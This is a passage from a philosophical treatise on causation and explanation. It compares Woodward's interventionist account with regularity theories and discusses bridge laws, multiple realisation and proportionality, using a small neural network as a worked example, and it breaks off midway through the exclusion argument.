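Let X be the barometer's reading and Y the occurrence of a storm. A fall in atmospheric pressure causes both. Suppose someone pushes the needle to "low" and clamps it there. This meets the cause condition because the push moves the needle, and the switch condition because the clamped needle no longer responds to the pressure. The route condition excludes lowering the reading by lowering the pressure of the whole region, which could bring on a storm by a route bypassing the needle. The independence condition excludes moving the needle only when the pressure falls. Tossing a coin to decide when to move it would remove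 the correlation between the intervention and the pressure.

Suppose the pressure falls on 20 per cent of days, the barometer always registers it, and storms follow on 80 per cent of those days and 5 per cent of the others. Storms then occur on 20 per cent of all days (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05). The probability of a storm is 0.8 when someone observes a low reading, but 0.2, the same as on any day, when someone sets the reading to "low" after a coin toss. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the first probability as P(Y | X = x) and the second as P(Y | do(X = x)). The reading is good evidence of a storm but does not cause it, because no intervention on the reading would change whether a storm occurs.

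Later work relaxed the switch condition. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines showed in 2007 that researchers can also learn about causes from "soft" interventions, which influence X without cutting it off from its usual causes. For example, an experimenter can give people random amounts of extra money while they keep their ordinary incomes. In the network, adding a random amount to h1 is a soft intervention, while replacing h1 with 0 is a hard one.

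Woodward's theory requires only that an intervention be possible, but the meaning of "possible" is not obvious. The moon's gravity causes the tides, yet any process powerful enough to move the moon might also disturb the tides directly and so break the route condition. Woodward answers that the intervention need not be physically possible. People need a coherent idea of the change and some basis for working out its results, which Newton's theory provides for the moon. By this standard, the genes that control pigment can be a cause of a raven's being black, but being a raven cannot, since no one has a coherent idea of changing a raven into a lizard. Pearl's approach is simpler, since he replaces the function for X with a constant and does not ask how this could happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, Alexander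 Reutlinger argues that this simpler notion, with Lewis's miracles to make the change, would do everything that Woodward's conditions do.

### Total, direct and contributing causes

Woodward distinguishes several kinds of cause. X is a total cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution. In the network, h1 is a total cause of y because setting h1 to 0 on (1,0,0,0) lowers y from 0.01 to 0.

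X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y while other interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed at some value. With g1 at 1 and both g2 and g4 at 0, raising g3 from 0 to 1 lowers y from 1 to 0.01, so g3 is a direct cause of y. With g1 and g4 at 1 and g2 at 0, activating g3 also changes the answer from "different relation" to "same relation". Activating g3 never changes the answer in the opposite direction, whatever values the other units have. An interventionist can therefore say that g3 is a cause of the output but that its activity does not bring about "different relation".

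Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. In the model with all thirteen variables, h1 is not a direct cause of y, because it acts only through the second layer. h1 is a direct cause of y in a model that leaves out the second layer.

A variable can also affect another along two routes whose effects cancel. Suppose the last two weights in the network were exactly −1 instead of −0.99. Activating h1 on (1,1,0,0) would then raise g1 and g3 equally, and their effects on y would cancel. Setting h1 to any non-negative value would not change y on any input, so h1 would not be a total cause of y. But setting h1 to 1 on (1,1,0,0) while holding g3 at 0 would raise y to 1. In Woodward's terms, h1 would therefore be a contributing cause of y. X is a contributing cause of Y if and only if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X would change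 Y when all variables outside the chain are held fixed at some values.

An example from the philosopher Michael McDermott shows that a causal chain between two events is not enough to make the first a cause of the second. A dog bites a bomber's right hand, so the bomber presses the detonator with the left hand, and the bomb explodes. The bite affects how the bomber presses the detonator, and whether the bomber presses it affects the explosion. This chain makes the bite a cause of the explosion on Lewis's definition, but not on Woodward's, because the bomb would have exploded even without the bite.

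All three definitions concern variables in general. To find out what caused the output on a single run, Woodward holds the other variables at their actual values, with some additions to deal with backup causes.

### Explanation and invariance

If causes are means of changing effects, a causal explanation should show how the effect would change. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, illustrates this with the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. The wire is divided into tiny segments, each with a charge dq. By Coulomb's law, a segment at distance s contributes dE = (1/4πε₀)(dq/s²) to the field, where ε₀ is a constant. Adding these contributions as vectors gives a field of strength E = (1/2πε₀)(λ/r), where λ is the charge per unit of length and r is the distance from the wire.

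This is a good covering-law explanation, since it deduces the field from a law and a description of the wire. But it also answers what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. Doubling the charge would double the field, and doubling the distance would halve it. The same method shows that the field outside a charged sphere would be (1/4πε₀)(Q/r²), where Q is the total charge and r is now the distance from the centre. The explanation also shows which factors make no difference, for example whether the wire is copper or iron.

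Woodward holds that answering a range of what-if questions is both necessary and sufficient for explaining something. A deduction can fail to do this. In Wesley Salmon's example, a man regularly takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. One can deduce this from the generalisation that people who take the pills regularly do not become pregnant, but he would not have become pregnant without them either.

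We can use a generalisation to answer such questions only if it keeps holding when someone intervenes on the conditions it mentions, a property called invariance. Woodward's example of a generalisation that lacks invariance is "All the coins in my pocket are dimes". It remains true when the weather changes, but not when someone puts another kind of coin into the pocket, because doing so would not turn that coin into a dime. Mill and Lewis needed a theory of laws to exclude the regularity about the isotope and the Gettysburg Address. That regularity also lacks invariance, since making another atom decay would not produce a famous speech.

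Invariance also comes in degrees. Suppose a plant's height depends on water and fertiliser according to Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U, where U covers everything else. The equation may hold for modest changes in either amount, but it would fail if someone flooded the plant or heated it to 1,000°C. No one would call it a law of nature, yet Woodward thinks it can explain differences in height within the range where it holds. Coulomb's law also fails at distances so small that quantum effects matter. The law and the plant equation therefore differ only in degree, and there is no sharp division between laws and accidents.

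For the network, one can calculate the limits exactly. On (1,0,1,0), both h1 and h3 are active and the answer is "same relation". With h3 held at 1, the network still gives that answer when h1 is set to any value from 1/199 to 199. At h1 = 200, y is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, so the answer changes. The generalisation that the network answers "same relation" when both h1 and h3 are active is therefore invariant over a wide but limited range. By contrast, the formula for y gives the right output for every setting of g1 to g4.

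Woodward adds that explanations are deeper if they rely on relationships with a wider range of invariance. For example, ignoring error terms, one model of three quantities could be Y = 2X and Z = X + 3Y, and another could be Y = 2X and Z = 7X. The two models agree on all ordinary observations, because substituting 2X for Y in the first gives Z = 7X. But if someone raises Y by 1 while X stays the same, the first model predicts that Z will rise by 3, while the second predicts no change. If the first model is right, Z = 7X stops holding once anyone breaks the link between X and Y, so it holds under fewer interventions than Z = X + 3Y.

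### Common causes and the direction of explanation

Interventions distinguish causes from factors that merely accompany an effect, without the irregularities that Graßhoff and May needed. Sounding the Manchester hooters at noon would not send anyone in London home, and this is true even if no one ever tests it.

Interventions also settle the direction of explanation. Changing the height of a flagpole changes its shadow, but changing the shadow with a second lamp doesn't change the pole's height. In the network's task-level description, the pattern "C is 1 if and only if B1 = B2" is symmetric in the three variables, but the effects of intervening on them are not. Setting B1 changes C, while setting C changes neither B1 nor B2, and this difference exists even if no fault occurs.

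Researchers who cannot intervene have to infer the direction of causation from other evidence. Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, discusses machine learning methods that do this with observational data, using assumptions about which factors are independent and which relationships are invariant. Elliott and Lange (2021), in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, a response to Woodward, object that any connection between statistical independence and causal direction is contingent at best. They doubt that causal direction consists in independence. Independence can still be useful evidence of direction in many actual cases.

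### The objection from circularity

Woodward defines causes in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes. The definition therefore cannot explain causation to someone who has no causal concepts, and Woodward accepts that it does not reduce causation to anything else.

Woodward replies that the circularity is harmless. Finding out whether X causes Y requires knowing what changed X and what else affects Y, but not already knowing whether X causes Y. The route condition requires that any effect of the intervention I on Y go through X, which leaves open whether there is such an effect. Under Woodward's definition, omissions can also be causes. A gardener's failure to water a plant counts as a cause of its death, because an intervention on the watering would have kept the plant alive. The failure does not count as a cause on theories that require a continuous physical process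 from cause to effect, such as a transfer of energy.

Some critics think this defends only part of the project. Henk de Regt accepted the reply for a theory of how to test causal claims, but not for a theory of what they mean. Strandin argues that the account fails as a definition, although part of it helps to explain why manipulating things is such a good way to learn about causes. *Methodology, Ontology, and Interventionism* (Woodward, 2014) takes a similar view, presenting the account as a contribution to methodology and not to metaphysics. So the objection succeeds against a reductive definition, but it does not show that the conditions are empty or that experiments based on them are unreliable.

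### The objection from laws

Menzies asked whether an intervention on X changes Y because X causes Y, or X causes Y because an intervention on X would change Y. If the second is right, something has to make the statement about the intervention true. Suppose no one ever sets h1 to 0 on the input (1,0,0,0). The network's answer would still have flipped if someone had, but no actual run makes this true. Stathis Psillos argues that interventionist counterfactuals need laws to make them true. Others have suggested explaining causation directly in terms of the laws, which would make interventions unnecessary.

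The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies by separating the demand for a scientific explanation of a counterfactual from the demand for an account of what makes it true. If patients would recover more often after an intervention that gave them a certain drug, chemistry and biology can presumably explain why. It does not follow that one can state what makes the counterfactual true without mentioning any counterfactuals or possibilities. That would require a successful reduction of laws and mechanisms, which is still in dispute. *Interventionism and the Missing Metaphysics* (Woodward 2014) also answers critics who ask for such foundations.

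Psillos's objection still has some force. In the case of the moon, Woodward relies on Newton's theory to determine what would happen, because no one can perform the experiment. But laws do not make interventions unnecessary. As with the flagpole, a law can support deductions in both directions even when causation runs in only one. In quantum physics, a conservation law links the spins of certain pairs of particles, yet most physicists deny that one spin causes the other. An interventionist can agree by requiring that interventions be possible in a substantial sense, since no one can use one spin to control the other. Laws may therefore be part of what makes causal claims true, but one still has to say which lawful dependences are causal.

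### The objection from discovery

In *Interdefining Causation and Intervention* (2009), Baumgartner grants that the circular definition is informative but argues that no one could use it to discover causes. To establish that I₁ is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y, a researcher must show that I₁ causes X. By Woodward's definition, this requires a possible intervention I₂ on I₁. But I₂ qualifies only if it causes I₁, which requires a further intervention I₃, and so on. The route condition starts another regress, because checking that I₁ does not affect Y by a path that bypasses X requires holding X fixed, and this takes another intervention that must itself meet the conditions.

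Woodward could reply that researchers often know when something is an intervention. In a drug trial, they toss a coin to decide who receives the treatment, and no one seriously doubts that the coin affects recovery only through the treatment. Baumgartner agrees that people know this, but asks how they know it. If they apply Woodward's definition, the regress returns. If they rely on a rule of thumb, someone must be able to check the rule. For example, a buyer can use a ring's price to judge whether it is gold because a chemist could test the metal. Baumgartner argues that there is no such test for interventions, because no one can finish applying the definition. He concludes that people who trust the coin must understand causation in some other way.

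Assuming that a variable is an intervention does not solve the problem either. Suppose four variables, I, X, Y and Z, are all correlated, but I, Y and Z are independent of one another given X. Four causal structures fit these data. Either X causes the other three, or one of the three causes X, which causes the remaining two. If we assume that I is an intervention variable for X, only the structure in which I causes X is left. But making the same assumption about Y or Z instead leaves a different structure, and the data do not show which assumption is correct.

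One response is to look for causal knowledge that does not depend on Woodward's definition. Victor Gijsbers and Leon de Bruin have proposed that people start from their experience of acting and extend what they learn to other causes. In work on networks, the regress often ends more simply. A researcher who sets h1 to 0 in the program can see that the stored value is 0 every time that line runs, and can inspect the rest of the program for other effects. This is enough for practical purposes, but it relies on regularities and on prior knowledge of how the program works, as Baumgartner would expect. His objection therefore shows that Woodward's definition cannot be the only source of causal knowledge, but it does not count against experiments. Baumgartner regards them as one of the most effective ways of finding causes, and thinks their methods should either take causation as basic or define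 it independently of interventions, for example by regularities.

### Reduction, laws and evidence

Baumgartner's regularity theory is thus meant to analyse causation without using causal terms, while Woodward's theory is not. The regularity theorist would have an advantage if this reduction worked, but *Metaphysics of Causation*, a survey of the main theories, concludes that none of them provides a complete reductive analysis.

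Interventionist and regularity accounts also disagree about laws. Hempel required every explanation to include at least one law. Baumgartner's regularities need not be laws of nature, but they must hold without exception. Woodward requires only that a generalisation be invariant under some range of interventions. The formula for y applies to one small network and would fail if someone changed the network's weights, but it can explain the output as long as the weights stay the same.

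Interventionists accept observational as well as experimental evidence about causes, although the philosopher Nancy Cartwright has accused them of tying causation too closely to one test. They take observational evidence to support claims about what would happen under an intervention. Such evidence depends on further assumptions. One is Reichenbach's Principle, which Papineau states as the claim that correlated quantities must be causally linked. Woodward rejects it as a general truth, which is why the conditions on an intervention include a separate requirement of independence.

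The two accounts differ on what the evidence shows. When someone sets g3 by hand, a regularity theorist thinks the run adds to the pattern that causation consists in, while an interventionist thinks it shows how the output already depended on g3.

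## Higher-level causes on the regularity view

On a regularity account, a law or pattern must connect a cause to its effect at any level of description. If it is a law that sharp pains lead to anxiety, then sharp pains cause anxiety in the same sense that heat causes mercury to expand. To accept the causes that psychologists and biologists cite, a regularity theorist must therefore find laws at their level. Either those laws follow from the laws of physics, or the higher-level sciences have laws of their own.

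### Reduction by bridge laws

In Ernest Nagel's classic 1961 model of reduction between sciences, one theory reduces to another if its laws follow from the other's laws together with bridge laws, which connect the terms of the two theories. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives an example from cooking. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. A chemist identifies baking soda with NaHCO₃, a sour taste with the presence of H⁺ ions, and the gas in the bubbles with CO₂. Chemistry implies that NaHCO₃ and H⁺ ions together produce CO₂, so the cooks' law follows.

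A reduction like this supports the higher-level causal claim, since a law of chemistry now connects the baking soda with the bubbles. But it requires each kind in the higher-level theory, meaning each category that appears in its laws, to correspond by law to a single kind in the lower-level theory. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that mental states do not meet this requirement. If pain corresponded to one physical-chemical state, that state would have to occur in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and could not occur in the brain of any physically possible creature that cannot feel pain.

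### Fodor's laws with exceptions

*Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) extended this argument to the special sciences, meaning all sciences other than basic physics. One of its examples is Gresham's law in economics, according to which bad money drives out good, because people spend debased coins and hoard sound ones. Some monetary exchanges involve strings of wampum, some banknotes and some signing a cheque, so a physical description that covered them all would be a long list of unrelated alternatives. To support a bridge law, the description would also have to cover every exchange that could ever take place. Fodor concluded that monetary exchange is not a physical kind, even though each exchange is a physical event.

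He therefore replaced bridge laws with weaker bridge statements of the form:

S if and only if P1 or P2 or … or Pn

Suppose it is a law of economics that S brings about T, where S and T are higher-level kinds that different physical kinds can realise. If this law has no exceptions, each realiser of S is connected with some realiser of T by physical laws, which explain how events come to conform to the economic law. But no physical law connects the whole list of S's realisers, joined by "or", with the corresponding list for T. In Fodor's comparison, it is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates and a law that friction causes heat, but it is not a further law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat.

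Fodor could also explain why the laws of the special sciences have exceptions even if the laws of physics have none. One realiser of S may have no lawful connection to any realiser of T. In the example network, a mismatch in both pairs normally leads to "same relation", but this task-level law fails in this way when someone sets h1 to 200 on the input (1,0,1,0). The first pair still counts as mismatched because h1 is active, and the formula for y explains the failure. Economists could avoid exceptions by treating every physical form of money as a separate kind, but they would then have no generalisations about money in general.

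A regularity theorist cannot adopt this view unchanged, because neither constant conjunction nor Baumgartner's regularities allow exceptions. A higher-level law that sometimes fails needs an added condition that excludes the failures. If Fodor is right about where exceptions come from, this condition will often be physical.

### Kim on jade and pain

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted for the sake of argument that mental states have many realisers, but argued that this counts against laws of psychology. His example is jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose geologists observe millions of green samples of jade, then discover that all of them were jadeite. The samples are strong evidence that jadeite is green, but not evidence about nephrite. "Jade is green" therefore lacks projectibility,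 the property of laws that allows observed instances to support predictions about new ones.

One might object that any kind can be split this way, since every emerald is either African or non-African. Kim replies that African and non-African emeralds are similar in the relevant respects, while jadeite and nephrite are not. Without a requirement of similarity, green emeralds would support the claim that everything that is either an emerald or a swan is green, which implies that swans are green.

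Kim then asks why pain should be different from jade. Suppose one neural state realises pain in humans, another in reptiles and another in Martians. If sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, this is because of how human brains are wired, so it gives no reason to expect the same of Martians. Kim also argues that an instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it on that occasion, because any others would have to emerge without a physical explanation. Sciences group things into kinds by their causal powers, so if the realisers of pain have different powers, pain is not a scientific kind.

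On this view, psychology divides into separate theories for humans, reptiles and Martians, each of which reduces to the physiology of its own species. Kim calls these local reductions. Ned Block objected that these reductions leave out what all pains have in common. Kim replies that pains share a pattern of typical causes and effects, so people can apply one concept to all of them, but a shared concept need not correspond to a single kind in the world.

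The strength of Kim's argument depends on how much the realisers differ. In the example network, h1 and h2 affect later units only through their sum, a, so they have the same causal powers. By Kim's standard, "h1 or h2 is active" is more like "African or non-African emerald" than like jade, and a test that activates only h1 supports predictions about h2.

The argument is stronger when the realisers are whole networks. A second network could have eight units, each responding to exactly one of the eight inputs that call for "different relation", with a positive output if any of the eight is active. The same task-level law would hold for this network on all sixteen inputs. But disabling one of its units would change one answer, while disabling h1 in the original network changes four, so a law about the effects of damage does not carry over from one network to the other.

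Callender and Cohen (2010), in *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood*, discuss the worry that laws shared by such different systems would require a conspiracy among fundamental particles. Loewer (2009) takes up a related question, which Fodor asked in defending his view against Kim, in *Why is there anything except physics?* In some cases there is an ordinary explanation for the shared laws. People accept as money only what works as money, and training changes networks that give wrong answers. Such processes produce the same behaviour in physically different systems without making the systems alike in other ways. Kim's argument therefore limits how many laws a multiply realised kind supports, but does not show that it supports none.

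### Laws relative to a set of kinds

Lewis's best-system account creates a separate difficulty for higher-level laws. Lewis wanted the competing systems to use only perfectly natural properties, which are presumably those of fundamental physics. Entropy is not one of them, so the hypothesis that the early universe had low entropy would have to be restated in terms of particles. This would require listing infinitely many possible arrangements, and the hypothesis would no longer be simple.

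In 2009, Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender proposed dropping the restriction to natural properties. They argued that one can compare the simplicity and strength of two systems only if both use the same basic categories, so each science should have its own competition between systems. As Backmann and Reutlinger explain in *Better Best Systems*, a true generalisation is then a law of biology if and only if it belongs to the best system stated in biological terms. *Three Ontological Options for the Laws of the Best System* (Demarest and Wilhelm, 2026) includes this approach among the current variants of Lewis's theory.

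An obvious objection is that the proposal makes it too easy for a statement to count as a law. Lewis imagined a predicate F that applies to everything in exactly those worlds where some complete theory is true. "Everything is F" is then very short and implies the whole theory. Cohen and Callender accept that this sentence is a law relative to F, but add that nobody is interested in F. Urbaniak and Leuridan (2018), in *Challenging Lewis's challenge to the best system account of lawhood*, argue that the problem is less dangerous than it looks and that solving it requires neither natural properties nor relative laws.

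This proposal makes it easy for a truth to count as a law, though a false generalisation about prices remains false whatever categories economists choose. What counts as a law matters for causation if causes are whatever the laws connect with effects. Cohen and Callender are willing to make causation relative to a choice of kinds too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis's theory already has a milder form of this consequence.

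The false cause in the example network, g3, shows how serious the problem is. Let Q be the property of having exactly one of g3 and g4 active. On ordinary inputs, Q always goes with the answer "different relation". Relative to Q, this regularity is the best possible law about the answer, and it is shorter than any law that uses B1 and B2 separately, even though g3's activity does not cause that answer.

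Cohen and Callender suggest that scientists who prefer different kinds can still compare their systems by how well each system accounts for a shared set of observations. For the network, these observations could be the inputs and answers, including those from runs in which someone holds g3 at a fixed value. The table shows how many of the sixteen answers each law gets wrong.

| Law for "different relation" | Ordinary runs | g3 held at 0 | g3 held at 1 |
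|---|---|---|---|
| Four clauses over h1 to h4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Two clauses over B1 and B2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| One clause over Q | 0 | 8 | 4 |

The law over Q does worst, so a regularity theorist has a reason to reject it that does not depend on anyone's interests. As before, this reason holds only if the runs with a fixed g3 actually take place. The comparison also gives no reason to prefer the units to B1 and B2, or B1 and B2 to the units.

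Exceptions cause further trouble for kind-relative laws. Backmann and Reutlinger point out that a special-science law seems false if taken without qualification and trivial if it means only "this holds unless something interferes". Markus Schrenk, whose *Better best systems and the issue of cp-law* combines kind-relative systems with laws that have exceptions, has suggested listing the exceptions individually. The law about tigers would then be that all tigers have orange and black stripes except Bino, an albino, and any others like him. Backmann and Reutlinger object that the list does not explain why Bino is an exception.

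A better qualification would describe the interfering conditions, but this often requires the terms of another science. In the network, a mismatch in both pairs leads to "same relation" unless a or b is more than 199 times as large as the other. B1 and B2 record only whether each pair matches, so they cannot express this condition. Adding the activations to the vocabulary solves that problem but may make the law about B1 and B2 redundant, since the laws about units already imply it. Kind-relative systems were meant to avoid this difficulty.

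Idealised laws cause a similar problem. Economists state the law of demand for perfect competition, which assumes, among other things, that every buyer and seller has complete information. Real markets almost never meet this condition, so the law is either false of them or true only because it hardly ever applies. Cohen and Callender could follow philosophers who allow some laws to be literally false, but their own account requires laws to be true. The proposal therefore allows too many categories and too few exceptions. It works best for higher-level laws that hold exactly, as the law over B1 and B2 does on ordinary runs.

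### Parts that constitute a whole

h1's activity realises a mismatch in the first pair and is not a separate, earlier event, so the relation between them is not causal. Philosophers of neuroscience use "constitution" for the similar relation between a mechanism's behaviour and the activities of its parts. Carl Craver's influential account of constitution relies on interventions, while Jens Harbecke's *Mechanistic Constitution in Neurobiological Explanations* (2010) and Mark Couch's 2011 work use regularities.

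Harbecke applies Graßhoff and May's condition for causes to the relation between parts and wholes. On his account, a part's activity helps to constitute the behaviour of the whole if it belongs to a minimally sufficient condition on a minimally necessary list. Unlike a cause, the part lies within the whole and is active while the whole behaves as it does. Harbecke's main example is spatial learning and memory in rats, which neuroscientists explain by activities in the hippocampus, such as changes in the strength of the connections between cells.

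The regularity account handles backup parts well. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) discusses human kidneys, either of which can regulate the concentration of blood plasma by itself. Removing one kidney does not stop the regulation, so this experiment could wrongly suggest that the kidney plays no part in it. On a regularity account, each kidney's activity belongs to a different sufficient condition, so both count as playing a part.

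Parts that merely accompany the behaviour are harder to exclude. Blood flow in the brain rises when people perform cognitive tasks, but Craver denies that the rise is part of the mechanism, because preventing it would not stop someone from performing the task. As with the Manchester hooters, regularities alone can distinguish the rise from the relevant neural activity only if one sometimes occurs without the other.

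In the network, the first pair is mismatched if and only if h1 or h2 is active. This is one of Fodor's bridge statements, and neither h1 nor h2 is redundant in it, so both units can constitute the mismatch. On ordinary inputs, g3 is also active exactly when the first pair is mismatched. But g3 becomes active one step after h1 and h2, so it cannot be a constituent of the first-layer state, because part and whole must be active together. The distinction between part and whole also gives constitution a direction, which "if and only if" alone does not.

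### What the shorter law gains

The two most plausible laws for the answer "different relation" are now:

- Units: the four clauses that Mackie's theory gave, the first of which is that h1 is active and h3 and h4 are not.
- Task-level concepts: B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, or B1 = 0 and B2 = 1.

The law about units has four clauses with three conditions each, or twelve conditions in all. The law about B1 and B2 has two clauses with two conditions each, or four in all. The bridge statements that define B1 and B2 by the units add another four, for a total of eight. The difference grows quickly with the number of realisers. If a hundred different units could each signal a mismatch within a pair, the law about units would have 200 clauses and 20,200 conditions, while the law about B1 and B2 would still have four conditions, plus 200 for the bridge statements.

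The shorter law also has a wider scope. It holds in the second network, which has no h1, and it would describe a child or a chimpanzee who performed the task without mistakes. Mill, who thought that the laws of nature were the most general regularities, would have counted this in its favour. But the longer law identifies which unit was active, which helps someone who wants to repair the network. Both laws support equally good deductions of the answer on (1,0,0,0).

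A regularity theorist probably cannot call the shorter law the better explanation. On Lewis's version, the properties of the units are presumably closer to the natural ones, so the law about B1 and B2 is at best a consequence of more basic laws. On Cohen and Callender's version, each law is best relative to its own kinds, and no neutral measure makes two clauses in one vocabulary simpler than four in another. Baumgartner's theory also gives no reason to prefer either law. It does not allow B1 in the same set of factors as h1 and h2, so neither can make the other redundant, and B1 and h1 can both be causes of the answer, each in its own set.

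The theory's emphasis on non-redundancy does not by itself favour B1. On (1,0,0,0), the answer would be the same if h2 had been active instead of h1, so one could remove the redundant detail by citing "h1 or h2 is active", which is the state B1 = 0. But Mackie's test and its successors remove whole factors from a condition rather than replacing them with weaker ones. If they allowed such replacements without limit, one could weaken the whole condition further, to "exactly one pair is mismatched", which is still sufficient for "different relation" but does not specify which pair is mismatched. A regularity theorist who prefers B1 and B2 therefore needs a reason to stop weakening the condition at that point, and the regularities themselves do not provide one.

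## Higher-level causes on the interventionist view

On an interventionist account, B1 is a cause of the network's answer if some intervention on B1 would change the answer, even if there is no law about B1. On the input (1,0,0,0), changing h1 and h2 from (1,0) to (0,1) leaves B1 at 0, and the answer is still "different relation". Changing them to (0,0) sets B1 to 1, and the answer becomes "same relation". The answer therefore depends on whether the first pair is mismatched, whichever unit signals the mismatch.

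Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, treats this as only a minimal condition for causation. A person's anger or a rise in interest rates can be a cause, because causes need not be small, physical or natural. But h1, B1 and many stranger variables all meet the condition for the same answer, so an interventionist needs further standards for choosing among causes. An interventionist also has to show that interventions on higher-level variables are possible.

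### Causes in psychology

Psychologists rarely have exceptionless laws to cite, so on a covering-law account many of their explanations are incomplete. The philosopher Michael Rescorla argues that an interventionist account suits psychology better. On this view, psychologists explain what people perceive or do by specifying how their perceptions or actions would have differed if an intervention had changed certain factors, including psychological states.

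Rescorla's main examples are Bayesian models of perception, in which what people see depends on both the light reaching the eye and their prior assumptions. One such assumption is that light comes from above, which is why a shaded disc that is brighter at the top looks like a bump rather than a dent. In 2004, Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst let people touch shaded shapes whose bumps and dents were consistent with light from a different direction. This shifted people's assumption about the light, and they then saw shaded shapes differently.

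The experiment also changed the participants' other mental states. For instance, they came to believe they had taken part in a psychology experiment. Rescorla replies that if such a belief affected what they saw, it did so only through the assumption about light, so the experiment can still count as an intervention on that assumption.

This explanation works even if no one knows which neural changes made up the shift. Rescorla still counts some neural details as explanatory, such as certain cells in the visual area V5, because stimulating them changes how people perceive motion. Other facts about V5 make no such difference, and adding them would not improve the explanation. Kim's worry about pain in Martians also matters less here, because an explanation of human perception needs a relationship that holds when someone intervenes on humans, not one that extends to every creature with the same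 psychological state.

### Proportionality

If h1 and B1 both cause the answer, we can still ask which is better to cite. Stephen Yablo answered this kind of question in 1992 with the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at red targets of any shade and at nothing else. When the pigeon pecks at a scarlet target, it seems better to say that it pecked because the target was red than because the target was scarlet. Yablo explains this by proportionality, the requirement that a cause be described with the detail that makes a difference to the effect and no more.

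Yablo's exact definition uses the distinction between a determinable, such as red, and its determinates, the more specific ways of being red, such as scarlet. A property C is proportional to an effect E if and only if both of these hold:

- For any determinable of C, if it had been present without C, E would not have occurred.
- For any determinate of C, if C had been present without it, E would still have occurred.

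Being scarlet fails the first condition, because a target of another shade of red would also have made the pigeon peck. Being coloured fails the second, because a target of a colour other than red would not have made it peck. Being red meets both. When the network's input is (1,0,0,0), the state (1,0) of h1 and h2 is like scarlet, since (0,1) would have led to the same answer. The mismatch in the first pair is like red. The regularities alone gave no reason to prefer B1 to the individual units, but proportionality gives the interventionist one.

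Some philosophers, including Christian List and Peter Menzies, go further and make proportionality a condition for being a cause at all. On this view, the state (1,0) would not be a cause of the answer. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober give an example against this view. Suppose Y depends on X, and X = 3 and X = 22 both lead to Y = 6. The value 3 is more specific than Y = 6 requires, but if X was 3, it would be absurd to deny that this caused Y to be 6.

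Woodward agrees that the claim about scarlet is true but faults it for omitting that other shades of red would also have made the pigeon peck. On this view, proportionality is a matter of degree. Among true causal claims about the same effect, one should prefer those that show more fully how the effect depends on its causes.

This version of proportionality is weaker than Yablo's because it permits the higher-level description without requiring it. A list of every shade that marks which ones make the pigeon peck shows how pecking depends on color as fully as "red" does. Likewise, the four clauses about h1 to h4 show how the answer depends on the first layer as fully as the two clauses about B1 and B2 do.

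### Conditional irrelevance

Leaving out the units is only acceptable if nothing relevant is lost. Woodward's test for this is conditional irrelevance. Lower-level variables are irrelevant to an effect, conditional on some higher-level variables, if three things are true:

- Interventions on the higher-level variables can change the effect.
- Interventions on the lower-level variables can change it too.
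- Once the higher-level variables are fixed, no further change in the lower-level variables that is consistent with those values makes any difference to the effect.

h1 and h2 pass this test when their activations are limited to the values they take on ordinary inputs. Ablating h1 can flip the answer, so h1 is relevant by itself. But once B1 is fixed at 0, the units can only be in state (1,0) or (0,1), and both give the same answer. The test is stricter than multiple realisation, because it also requires all the states that realise B1 = 0 to have the same effect.

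Irrelevance is relative to an effect and to a range of values. Setting h1 to 2 on (1,0,0,0) raises y from 0.01 to 0.02 but leaves B1 and the answer the same. The size of h1 is then irrelevant to the answer given B1, but relevant to y. With activations as extreme as h1 = 200, even the answer can change while B1 stays the same.

Complete irrelevance is rare outside such small cases, so Woodward also accepts weaker forms, in which the details make no difference for almost all of their values or for the values that usually occur. For example, given a gas's temperature and volume, almost every arrangement of its molecules leads to the same large-scale behaviour. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff made a similar point about a computer model that produces realistic fluid flow without getting the molecular details right. They wrote that if such details always mattered, no one could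 model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks.

*Autonomy generalised* builds on this criterion and allows a higher level to be partially independent, with some lower-level details mattering and others not. Psychology is probably such a case. If facts about neurons affect behaviour even when the psychological state is fixed, the best explanation will include variables from both levels.

Conditional irrelevance does not show that higher-level explanations are better than complete lower-level ones. The philosopher Brad Weslake thinks they can be better, because they apply to more possible systems. The ideal gas law, for instance, would also hold in a world with Newtonian instead of quantum mechanics. Woodward objects that the law would also hold in a world where little men pushed the molecules around in the right way, and that this possibility adds nothing to the law's explanatory value.

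Woodward claims only that the higher-level explanation is no worse than the lower-level one, and adds that the lower-level one often exists only in principle. Richard Feynman, for example, helped create the theory that describes electrons but said in the 1950s that he did not understand why superconductivity occurred. Explaining it required showing what superconductivity depends on, which John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later did. This limitation of lower-level explanations does not matter for the example network, where one can write out both explanations in full, but it matters a great deal for a model with billions of components.

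### The exclusion argument

All of this assumes that one can intervene on B1. Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, argues that Woodward's 2003 definitions make this impossible. His argument is a new version of Kim's argument against mental causation. Kim reasoned that if a mental state supervenes on a brain state, and the brain state is sufficient for some behaviour, then the mental state does not cause that behaviour. Otherwise the behaviour would be overdetermined, and so would everything else that mental states cause.

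The interventionist version does not need a premise about overdetermination. Applied to the network, it runs as follows:

1. B1 supervenes on h1 and h2 but is not identical to them.
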